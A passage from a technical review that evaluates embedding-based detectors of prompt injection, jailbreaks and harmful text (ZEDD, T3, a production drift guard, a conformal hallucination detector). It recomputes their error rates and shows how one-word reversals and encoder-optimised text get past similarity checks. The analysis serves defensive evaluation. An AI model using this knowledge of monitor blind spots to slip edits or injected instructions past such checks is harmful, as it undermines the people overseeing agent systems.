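| Clean | 1.7% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Encoding manipulation | 95.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| System leak | 91.6% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Prompt confusion | 90.5% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Jailbreak | 86.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Task override | 86.7% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.3% |

Attacks that rely on odd characters or formatting were the easiest to catch. The hardest were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and task overrides, which redirect the assistant to a different job. In one example from Sekar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 cleaned a jailbreak by removing the triple exclamation marks that made it look authoritative. A change that small would barely move the embedding, and the "clean" version may still have been harmful.

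When Sekar and colleagues raised the cap on false alarms from 3% to 10%, Sentence-BERT flagged 8.1% of clean pairs instead of 1.7%, but its recall rose by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any category. The attacks it missed must therefore have had drift well within the range of ordinary clean pairs. The larger encoders caught some of these attacks, so the encoder seems to have limited recall more than the threshold did.

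With the Llama encoder, ZEDD flagged 5.5% of clean pairs, exceeding its 3% cap. ZEDD applies the cap to a curve fitted to the clean scores, not to a count of actual false alarms, so the true rate will exceed the cap if the real scores have a longer tail than the curve. An operator with held-out clean pairs could avoid this by setting the threshold on them directly. Sekar and colleagues' main claim of a false-positive rate below 3% holds only for the average over the four encoders, 2.93%.

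### The false-positive rates don't add up

Sekar and colleagues also report accuracy, precision and recall for each encoder. Because the two classes are the same size, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pairs that pass:

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

Solving for the false-positive rate gives:

false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For Sentence-BERT, this is 1 + 0.8178 − 2 × 0.9075 = 0.0028, or about 0.3%. The reported rate is 1.7%. None of the other encoders match either:

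| Encoder | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported false-positive rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 99.65% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 95.85% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 96.58% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 96.27% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

With equal classes, the false-positive rate also equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For Sentence-BERT, this is 0.8178 × 0.0035 / 0.9965, or 0.3% again. The two formulas agree to within 0.1 percentage points for all four encoders, so accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with one another but not with the reported false-positive rates. Those rates may come from a different run or threshold. By the calculated rates, three of the four encoders exceed the cap, not just Llama.

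The Sentence-BERT results are also inconsistent. Overall recall is 81.8%, yet the lowest recall in any category is 86.2%. Overall recall can't be lower than the recall in every category, so the two sets of results can't come from the same decisions.

The difference matters most when attacks are rare. Among 10,000 emails with 100 attacks, Sentence-BERT would catch about 82 of the attacks. It would also raise 28 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 0.28%, for a precision of 75%. At 1.7%, it would raise 168, and precision would fall to 33%.

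### Using ZEDD on real email

An operator using ZEDD would first need a clean version of every incoming email. A language model could write one, as GPT-3.5 did for the test, but that would add a model call per email. Sekar and colleagues present ZEDD as lightweight, and scoring all the test pairs took less than eight minutes, or about 9 milliseconds per pair. That doesn't appear to include the time GPT-3.5 took to write the clean texts.

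The rewriting model would also process the attack, so it might follow the instruction or copy it into the "clean" version, which would leave little drift to detect. If the model could reliably remove malicious instructions, the operator could give the agent the cleaned email and skip the detector. The operator could also have a language model judge the email directly. In the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a prompted judge had a recall of 99.4%, compared with 60% to 68% for text classifiers. Those attackers tailored their emails to the defences, so the figures aren't directly comparable with ZEDD's.

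Sekar and colleagues' pairs may have made the test too easy. Each attack pair contains an email written by a competition participant and GPT-3.5's rewrite of it. If OpenAI's models wrote both texts in the clean pairs, as the description suggests, the encoder could have learned to tell human writing from machine writing. It might then give an ordinary customer email a high drift score. TrajAD's synthetic faults had a similar problem.

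Unlike most embedding-distance detectors, ZEDD needs examples of attacks. Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned its encoder on labelled attacks from the same competition as the test attacks, with the same goal and the same five categories. They call the method zero-shot because it needs no further training after that. Some test attacks may be near-copies of training attacks, because participants could submit many variants of one idea and removing duplicates doesn't remove close variants. Sekar and colleagues don't report keeping each team's emails on one side of the split between training and test data. They plan to test ZEDD on other kinds of text.

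### T3: distance from a collection of safe text

T3 needs neither a clean counterpart nor examples of attacks. Its main reference set has about 40,000 texts, mostly ordinary chatbot requests from public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. About 1,000 safe examples were enough for an AUROC of around 0.90. The method extends *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024), which was developed for images.

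T3 draws a ball around each reference text's embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each new text, but this one reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts in the same batch. With m reference texts, T3 computes four features for each new text:

- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside at least one reference text's ball, and 0 otherwise.
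- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by k × m.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new text's own ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

The features called precision and recall are different from the detector's precision and recall. Precision and density depend only on the new text and the reference set, while recall and coverage also depend on the rest of the batch.

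For example, suppose k is 1 and the reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. One batch contains normal texts at 1.5 and 2.2 and an attack at 9. A second batch contains the same three texts and a similar attack at 9.5.

| Feature | Normal text at 1.5 | Attack at 9, alone | Attack at 9, with another at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
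| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the attack is alone, its nearest neighbour in the batch is the normal text at 2.2, so its ball is large enough to include the reference text at 3. Its recall and coverage are the same as the normal text's. When a similar attack is nearby, the ball shrinks and no longer contains any reference text. Recall and coverage can therefore expose a group of similar attacks more easily than a single one.

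T3 computes the four features with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per text. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the numbers for safe texts only, whereas ZEDD's mixture has one component that represents attacks. The deviation score is high when T3's mixture assigns a low probability to a text's 12 numbers. Ganguly and colleagues also tested a version with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe texts.

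### What several encoders add

T3 feeds all three encoders' features into one model with one threshold. It therefore works more like adding scores than like the OR rule.

The clearest evidence for using several encoders comes from the earlier work on images. In a test that separated cars and similar vehicles from trucks and other utility vehicles, the best single encoder had an AUROC of 0.888 and the best pair 0.914. The reported false-positive rate at 95% recall was 61–79% with one encoder and 27–32% with two or three. Adding a third encoder to the best pair didn't help. One image encoder had learned by matching pictures with captions and the others from pictures alone, so they may have overlapped less than T3's three text encoders do.

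For text, Ganguly and colleagues report only that T3 continued to work well with different encoders. When they repeated the toxicity tests with a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters, T3's AUROC on a set of offensive social-media posts dropped from 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.89. This drop would suggest that using several encoders matters a lot if the larger one replaced all three, but it is unclear whether it did.

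### T3 against trained guard models

Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with guard models on collections of harmful text. Besides AUROC, they report what they define as the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts. The numbers don't fit this definition, since a false-positive rate is a share of the safe prompts. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported rate is 4.35%, which is 2 of the attacks but not a whole number of the safe prompts. In another test, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the reported rate is 22.17%, which is 133 of the toxic prompts and again not a whole number of the safe ones.

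The figures are therefore probably the share of attacks missed when the detector lets 95% of safe text through. On this reading, T3's headline claim of reducing false positives by up to 40 times is really about missed attacks at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%. The table follows that reading and uses the Gaussian-mixture version of T3:

| Test set | T3, AUROC | PolyGuard, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC | T3, missed | PolyGuard, missed | DuoGuard, missed |
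|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 3% | 53% | 75% |
| CivilComments | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 21% | 54% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 16% | 67% | 93% |
| WildGuardMix | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 38% | 77% | 84% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 54% | 72% | 99% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 59% | 78% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 67% | 65% | 96% |
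| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 78% | 73% | 81% |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 81% | 87% | 78% |

T3 did much better than the guard models on offensive posts and comments and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, both guard models had a higher AUROC than T3, and T3 missed at least two-thirds of the attacks. If 100 prompts in 10,000 were attacks, T3 would raise about 495 false alarms. It would catch 84 of the attacks if they were like those in AdvBench, for a precision of 15%, but only 33 if they were like those in HarmBench, for a precision of 6%.

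The guard models in this comparison were fairly weak baselines. The version of DuoGuard tested has half a billion parameters, and PolyGuard, which normally judges a prompt together with its reply, received the same dummy refusal with every prompt. Some others returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so Ganguly and colleagues couldn't adjust their thresholds to reach the target, and these models got an error of 100% on most tests. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used the probabilities behind Llama Guard 3's verdicts, it missed 36% of the HarmBench attacks, while T3 missed 67%.

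T3's best results may also be partly due to the type of text. OffensEval consists of social-media posts, but the safe texts are mostly requests to chatbots and the test includes no harmless posts, so a detector could score well just by recognising posts. The tests in other languages, where T3's AUROC stayed above 0.94, have a similar problem. Ganguly and colleagues describe the safe text as English, so a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also do well on the Japanese attacks.

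Testing many attacks together probably helped T3 too. On AdvBench, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so the attacks were usually closer to the centre of the safe text than other safe prompts were. T3 reached 0.97. Many of AdvBench's prompts are close variants of one another, and T3's recall and coverage features pick up such groups. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two features in a separate set of tests, the share of missed attacks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. T3 might therefore perform more like the version without these features when an agent receives one attack among thousands of normal messages.

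### Unfamiliar harmless text and model outputs

A detector that measures unfamiliarity should be tested on unusual but harmless text. OR-Bench comes closest to such a test, since it collects safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. T3 missed 22% of the toxic prompts in this test, about half as many as DuoGuard, while Llama Guard 3 missed 15%. But Ganguly and colleagues built the reference set from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the other 1,500 were no longer unfamiliar. The result shows that an operator can adapt T3 to a difficult kind of harmless text by adding examples to the reference set. T3's false-positive rate on kinds of harmless text missing from that set remains unknown.

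On the same benchmark, Ganguly and colleagues put a language model's written safety analysis in front of each prompt and embedded the combined text. Missed attacks rose from 22% to 33%. The researchers suggest that the analysis made borderline but safe prompts look more like harmful ones. With this method, the operator also gets no separate score from the language model to weight or ignore, unlike with the combinations of scores described earlier.

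T3 can score a model's outputs as well as its prompts, but in the only test of accuracy on outputs, T3 and every other method scored close to an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The test used pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, and treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The two replies in a pair often differed by only a few words, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and some chosen replies contained lists of profanities. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on a carefully selected reference set. However, an appendix lists hh-rlhf as a source for the reference set used in the main tests, so that set may have contained some of the same material.

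Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, to check replies as the model wrote them. Checking every 20 words or so added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. This test measured only speed, and there is no evidence yet that T3 can recognise a harmful reply partway through, though it is fast enough to stop one at that point.

### Attackers who know the detector

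*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that text optimised against an encoder can defeat safeguards that rely on its embeddings. Neither Sekar and colleagues nor Ganguly and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The competition's participants knew which defences they faced, but ZEDD wasn't one of them, so nobody wrote its test emails to keep drift low. Of the roughly 29,000 distinct emails that triggered the tool, only about 3,000 also got past the competition's defences. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate text to evade ZEDD's embeddings, and they recommend it only as a first line of defence.

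T3's closest test used the 46 attacks mentioned earlier, which come from HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 caught 44 of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. HILL's creators designed it to persuade a chatbot to answer and didn't optimise the prompts against T3's encoders, although Ganguly and colleagues describe the attacks as crafted to evade out-of-distribution detection. The safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection, so the test doesn't show whether T3 would flag real students asking about chemistry. Three encoders might be harder to fool at once than one, but Ganguly and colleagues didn't measure this.

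## An audited drift guard that passed reversed instructions

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a drift guard from a production agent system by changing one word in a clinical trial instruction. The original read "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." Replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" would give the drug to participants with a possible heart problem. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, and the guard fires only below 0.60, so it approved the change. ZEDD and T3 might fail against text optimised to fool their encoders, but this guard failed on an ordinary one-word edit.

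The guard checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. Like ZEDD, it measures drift, the cosine distance between the two texts' embeddings, but its encoder was not fine-tuned for the task. It flags the rewrite if the drift exceeds 0.4. Frias ran the guard on 56 harmful edits, which changed an instruction's meaning, and 15 faithful rewrites, and it flagged none of the 71. The harmful edits had cosine similarities between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993.

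An operator who tested the guard only on faithful rewrites would have seen no false positives and might have concluded that it worked well. If the test pairs were a random sample, these counts would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a recall of up to 5% and a false-positive rate of up to 18%.

Moving the threshold doesn't help much. A cutoff of 0.85 would catch at least one harmful edit without flagging any faithful rewrite, but catching every harmful edit would take a cutoff above 0.9997, which would flag every faithful rewrite. Frias measured the trade-off with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of normal items that pass. Guessing scores 0.5, and even with the threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58.

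### Weakened obligations and changed quantities

The 71 test pairs came from two sets. The first had 26 harmful edits and 5 faithful rewrites. The second had 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, and was written in a separate session with no access to the first set or to Frias's code. With drift as the deviation score, the AUROC was 0.285 on the first set and 0.267 on the second (95% interval 0.110 to 0.438). Harmful edits therefore usually had lower drift scores than faithful rewrites, so the guard rated them as safer. Reversing the rule to flag pairs that are too similar would raise the second AUROC to 0.73, but the guard would then flag unchanged instructions.

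Frias also reports the AUROC for four types of edit:

| Type of edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened obligation had less drift than every faithful rewrite. Such an edit could turn the shop agent's instruction "You must check the order before paying a refund" into advice that it may ignore. The poor result on quantities fits *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, which reports near-chance accuracy on numerical details.

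The guard did no better than chance on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, but it did even worse on obligations and quantities. The groups are small, so the ranking of the four types is less certain than the guard's overall failure.

### Why a reversal looks closer than a restatement

Reversing an instruction often takes a change of one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly every word. Frias measures this with Jaccard overlap, the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" keeps 10 of the instruction's 11 words, so the overlap is 10/12, or 0.83. A faithful restatement such as "Anyone whose chest feels tight must not receive the trial medication" shares only "the" and "chest" with the original, for an overlap of 2/20, or 0.10. In Frias's test texts, overlap with the original averaged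 about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

Cosine similarity follows the wording closely, so the reversal tends to score as the better match. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

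The documentation for LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, a tool that grades an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, gives another example. "The sky is yellow" scored 0.918 against "The sky is blue", above the tool's default pass mark of 0.8. A correct answer, "The sky is typically blue", scored lower, at 0.875, against a longer reference that explained why. The documentation warns that a high score doesn't always mean the answer is correct.

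### Separating wording from meaning

These examples could suggest that embeddings don't represent reversals at all. To find out, Frias built a test in which wording and meaning vary independently. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and use either similar or different words. For the instruction "Refund any order that arrives damaged", the variants could be:

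| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Refund every order that arrives damaged. | Customers get their money back if the parcel reaches them broken. |
| Opposite decision | Refund no order that arrives damaged. | Customers get nothing back if the parcel reaches them broken. |

Both variants in the left column have an overlap of 5/7 with the original, and both in the right column have an overlap of zero. A score that separates the two variants within a column therefore can't be doing so by counting shared words. Frias wrote four variants for each of ten originals in each of two tasks, for a total of 80 pairs. One task is to tell whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to tell whether a rewrite keeps a constraint. Frias matched the overlaps before running any encoder, because an earlier hand-written set had average overlaps of 0.72 and 0.52 in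 groups that should have been equal.

Frias first simulated the test that people would naturally write, using only reversals worded similarly to the original and faithful restatements worded differently. Across nine encoder configurations and two tasks, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.04 in the other five. On this test, every encoder seems to treat reversals as closer in meaning to the original than faithful restatements are.

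Frias then used all four variants and compared only pairs with similar overlap. The same configurations now had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median of 0.74 on hypotheses and 0.73 on constraints. Most of the encoders' embeddings therefore reflected some of the difference in meaning, but the much larger difference in wording hid it in the simulated natural pairs. The drift guard's configuration was an exception, scoring 0.535 on hypotheses and 0.440 on constraints. The guard keeps only 256 of its encoder's dimensions, but restoring the rest gave 0.490 and 0.550, so shortening the embeddings wasn't the only cause.

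The natural comparison, which does not match overlap, had misled Frias too. In an early analysis, restatements moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversals in all 180 cases, and Frias briefly took this as a main finding. When overlap was matched, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Each cell has only ten pairs, and most of the AUROCs for a single level of overlap have intervals that include 0.5. A language model generated the pairs as short software and clinical instructions, and a single annotator labelled them. The contrast between the two designs is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the scores of individual encoders may not hold.

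In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) also found large differences between encoders, using far more sentences. They inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places and compared how far each insertion moved the embedding. Both edits add one word, but only "not" should change the meaning much. On short English sentences from the web, the distributions of the two shifts overlapped by 36% for the LaBSE encoder and 95% for MPNet, so MPNet hardly distinguished the two edits. Including longer sentences raised LaBSE's overlap to 56%, so a reversal deep inside a paragraph of instructions is probably harder to detect than one in a short sentence.

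### Better encoders and the threshold problem

The best evidence for embeddings comes from two encoders in Frias's test, bge and mxbai. When reversals and paraphrases both shared about 72% of their words with the original, these encoders separated them with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.895 on hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 on constraints. If the scores followed the Gaussian pattern used earlier, the encoders would catch between 31% and 57% of reversals at a 5% false-positive rate, a big improvement on a guard that caught none.

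However, an operator can't get this performance with one threshold, because the right threshold depends on how much the wording has changed. Suppose that among pairs with similar wording, faithful rewrites have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 and reversals about 0.90. Among pairs with different wording, the figures might be 0.70 and 0.64. A threshold of 0.93 works for the first group but flags every faithful rewrite in the second. Lowering it to 0.67 works for the second group but passes every reversal in the first. In Frias's data, the best threshold differed between the two groups by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using one threshold for both groups instead of the best threshold for each lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15.

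The cutoffs in use do even worse. Frias tested five cutoffs between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and a vendor's advice, with all nine configurations on both tasks. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525, and the best of the 90 results was 0.70.

The advantage of the better encoders may also be limited to certain changes of meaning. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested 19 encoders on 900 English sentence pairs that share almost all their words, often in a different order. Some pairs are paraphrases and others aren't, and Deng matched the two groups for word overlap. Most encoders had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. The 19 included encoders from the bge family, so Frias's higher figures may be due to the type of edit or to the small sample.

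Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the first explanation in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They tested whether encoders place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. Two recent large encoders almost always did so when the sentences differed in a named entity, but struggled when they differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

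Training an encoder on such edits helps, but can make it worse at search. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, added reversals and similar edits to the training data of four encoders. The encoders became more sensitive to negation, but search scores dropped by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. Ralev and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable when one cosine score has to reflect both the subject of a text and its exact meaning. A drift guard doesn't need to be good at search, so its operator might accept the drop, but probably shouldn't if they also use the embeddings to recognise unfamiliar topics.

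Frias suggests building on encoders trained to recognise negation, such as the one in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025). That training lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. But it also teaches the encoder that a hedged sentence is close to the original, for example by matching "I will probably go to school" with "I will go to school". This could make weakened obligations, the drift guard's worst category in the first set, even harder to detect.

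### Adding a second signal

The best cutoff depends on word overlap, which software can measure, so an obvious fix is to use overlap as a second signal. Frias fitted a logistic regression on cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap, using the 80 balanced pairs, and then applied it unchanged to the drift guard's two test sets. It scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the separately written second set, where Frias had predicted at least 0.70.

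Frias doesn't label the measure, but it is almost certainly balanced accuracy. The first set allows 26 × 5 = 130 comparisons between a harmful edit and a faithful rewrite, so an AUROC of 0.750 would mean ranking 97.5 of them correctly, which requires a tied score. A balanced accuracy of 0.750 would mean that the repaired guard caught 13 of the 26 edits and passed all five rewrites. With so few rewrites, a single false alarm would have reduced the figure to 0.65.

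The repair probably failed because the link between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, mostly below those of the harmful edits, which averaged about 0.65. In the second set, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. Overlap helps interpret a cosine score, but it doesn't show whether the meaning has changed, so a rule that combines the two can still depend on one author's habits.

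Frias also tried an entailment model, which should suit the task better than comparing two separate embeddings because it reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from the other. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set but 0.533 on the second, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.71. The second set is too small to rule out a useful model, but it gives no evidence of one. Replacing the guard's encoder with mxbai failed on both sets, with AUROCs of 0.485 and 0.433.

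Frias tested the entailment model as a replacement for cosine similarity and didn't combine their decisions. At its current threshold, the guard flagged none of the 71 pairs, so an OR rule would give the same decisions as the entailment model alone, and an AND rule would flag none of the pairs. Adding the scores could be worse than using the entailment model alone, because most of the harmful edits have lower drift scores than the faithful rewrites.

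Larger studies have had better results with models that read both texts together, provided the models suit the task. In Deng's test, a classifier trained on the hidden activations of a language model that had read both sentences reached about 0.90 to 0.96 with most recent models. Among ready-made models that read both sentences together, one designed to rerank search results reached 0.94, but others scored between 0.55 and 0.64, no better than the encoders. Deng suggests that the weaker ones measure a passage's relevance to a query rather than whether two sentences mean the same thing.

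Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested a second scorer on about 210,000 requests from two public datasets. A semantic cache saves money by reusing an old answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. But "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are very similar and need different answers. Their cascade reuses an answer if the similarity is at least 0.97 and rejects it below a lower threshold. In between, a small model reads the new question with the old answer and decides whether to reuse it.

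For a fair comparison, they tested the cascade against a single similarity threshold that let through the same share of wrong answers. With a perfect second scorer, the cache could have reused answers for up to 21 percentage points more requests on chat data and 28 on search queries. A ready-made model used as the second scorer gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat data, but on search queries it did worse than the single threshold at five of six settings and tied at the other. Within the uncertain cases, it ranked candidates less accurately than the similarity score it was supposed to check.

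Once it was trained on each dataset's own labelled cases, the second scorer beat the single threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets. The largest gains were 6.9 points on chat data, 2.3 on search queries and 0.9 on questions from the website Quora. The scorer was tested on later requests from the same source, as it would be in use. But on several years of real customer-support messages, the share of correct matches drifted over time, and training on past labels made the cache worse. A second scorer can therefore correct some of cosine similarity's mistakes, but it needs labelled examples of them, and those examples can go out of date.

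### What this means for distance from a reference set

The audit covers detectors that compare two texts. Most of the detectors discussed so far measure distance from a reference set instead, and Frias didn't test any of those. The geometry still gives a limit on how much a small edit can affect them. If u and v are the embeddings of the original and the edited text, both scaled to length 1, the distance between them is:

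‖u − v‖ = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

For the study-drug edit, the distance between the original and edited embeddings is √(2 × 0.0392) = 0.28. The edit therefore can't change the text's Euclidean distance from a centroid or from its k-th nearest neighbour, or its cosine distance from a centroid, by more than 0.28. A change that large could cross a threshold, but the edit would have to move the embedding almost directly away from the reference. If the embedding moved in a random direction among 256 dimensions, its cosine distance from the centroid would typically change by about 0.02. For the edit with a similarity of 0.9997, the maximum change is 0.024.

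Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this limit. It magnifies small shifts in directions where normal texts hardly vary, so it could in principle detect a reversal that the other distances miss. But a clinical trial needs instructions both to administer the drug and to withhold it, so the difference between the two is probably part of the normal variation.

Detectors that rely on a reference set have a more basic problem. A drift guard can compare an instruction with the original, but a reference set shows only what instructions usually look like. "Administer the study drug" may be a normal instruction that is wrong for this participant, just as approving a refund is normal for the shop's agent but wrong for a customer who has already had one.

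Operators can check their own detectors for this failure before relying on them. None of the four software test suites that Frias examined included a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions. To run an equivalent test on a reference-set detector, an operator would take normal outputs, write the four kinds of variant for each, and compare the deviation scores. Frias's failed repairs suggest that someone other than the detector's developer should write the variants.

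## Plausible false answers in retrieval systems

Just as the drift guard compared an instruction with its rewrite, a detector can compare an answer with the documents it should be based on. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. The model should answer from those passages, but it sometimes changes facts or invents them. For example, if the shop's policy allows returns for 30 days, the agent might tell a customer 60.

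Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether embeddings can separate such false answers from faithful ones, meaning those that the retrieved passages support. The title refers to false answers that look faithful to an embedding. (Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the same phrase for errors that disappear when someone rewords the question.)

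Sinha gave each answer three scores:

- The embedding score is the cosine distance between the answer and the closest sentence in the source, using the encoder BGE-base.
- The entailment score is 1 minus the probability that the source implies the answer, according to a DeBERTa-v3-large entailment model.
- The word score is the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the source.

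The main detector averages the three, so its results are for a combination of scorers and not for embeddings alone.

### A threshold that guarantees recall

Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. The thresholds described earlier come from normal outputs and control the false-positive rate. Sinha's threshold comes from false answers and controls the share of them that the detector catches, so it needs labelled failures. The procedure has four steps:

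1. Collect n known false answers, called the calibration set, and score them. Sinha used about 600 per dataset.
2. Choose α, the share of false answers that the detector may miss. Sinha's main tests use 5%.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position α × (n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration answers and α is 10%. The threshold is the second-lowest score, because 0.10 × 20 = 2. If the two lowest scores are 0.21 and 0.34, the threshold is 0.34. A new false answer of the same kind is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking. The detector misses it in two of them, below 0.21 and between 0.21 and 0.34, so the probability of catching it is 18/20, or 90%. With 600 calibration answers and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 30th-lowest score.

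Sinha uses "coverage" to mean recall on false answers. The guarantee doesn't limit the false-positive rate, which is measured on faithful answers. In the example, coverage is 90% whether all the faithful answers score below 0.34 and none are flagged, or all score above 0.34 and every one is flagged. Even a useless score can meet the target, since flagging 95% of all answers at random gives 95% coverage and a 95% false-positive rate.

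The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 600 answers, the actual coverage typically varies by about one percentage point. The guarantee also holds only if new false answers resemble those in the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that conformal guarantees in retrieval systems are fragile when the data shift or the retrieved text contains distracting material.

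### From no false positives to 100%

Sinha made synthetic false answers from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, by pairing each question with a plausible answer from a different document. The detector caught 94% of them without flagging a single faithful answer. It did far worse on three datasets of text that language models had written:

| Dataset | Source of the false answers | False-positive rate at the 95% target |
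|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

These figures come from the paper's first version. Sinha revised it a day later, reporting 95.8% coverage on Natural Questions and 94.5% on HaluEval, with the same false-positive rates. On HaluEval, the detector therefore flagged every faithful answer but missed 5.5% of the false ones. Flagging 94.5% of answers at random would, on average, catch the same share of false answers with slightly fewer false alarms.

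The other two rates are less certain. The RAGTruth rate comes from 65 faithful answers, of which the detector flagged 57, so its 95% interval runs from 77% to 94.5%. In WikiBio, 92% of the texts are false, so a test on 100 of them would include only about eight faithful ones.

The swapped answers were easy to detect because they usually bring in the names and subject of another document, and embeddings are good at detecting a change of subject. A plausible false answer keeps the subject and changes a detail, much like the one-word reversals in the drift guard's test. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about preparing for an ultrasound that recommends 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures, while the source gives 24 to 30. Answers in RAGTruth average 131 words, and one unsupported phrase makes an answer count as false, so most of a false answer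 can be correct.

Niu and colleagues also count a true statement as false if it is missing from the source, such as a correct name that the model learned in training. This suits a test of faithfulness to the source, but it means that some of the "false answers" in RAGTruth would not mislead anyone.

### Why combining the scores didn't help

Sinha's revised version compares the separate scores and two ways of combining them on HaluEval:

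| Scorer | AUROC | False-positive rate at the 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.72 | 100% |
| Entailment | 0.81 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.65 | 100% |
| Average of the three | 0.81 | 100% |
| Logistic regression on the three | 0.83 | 100% |

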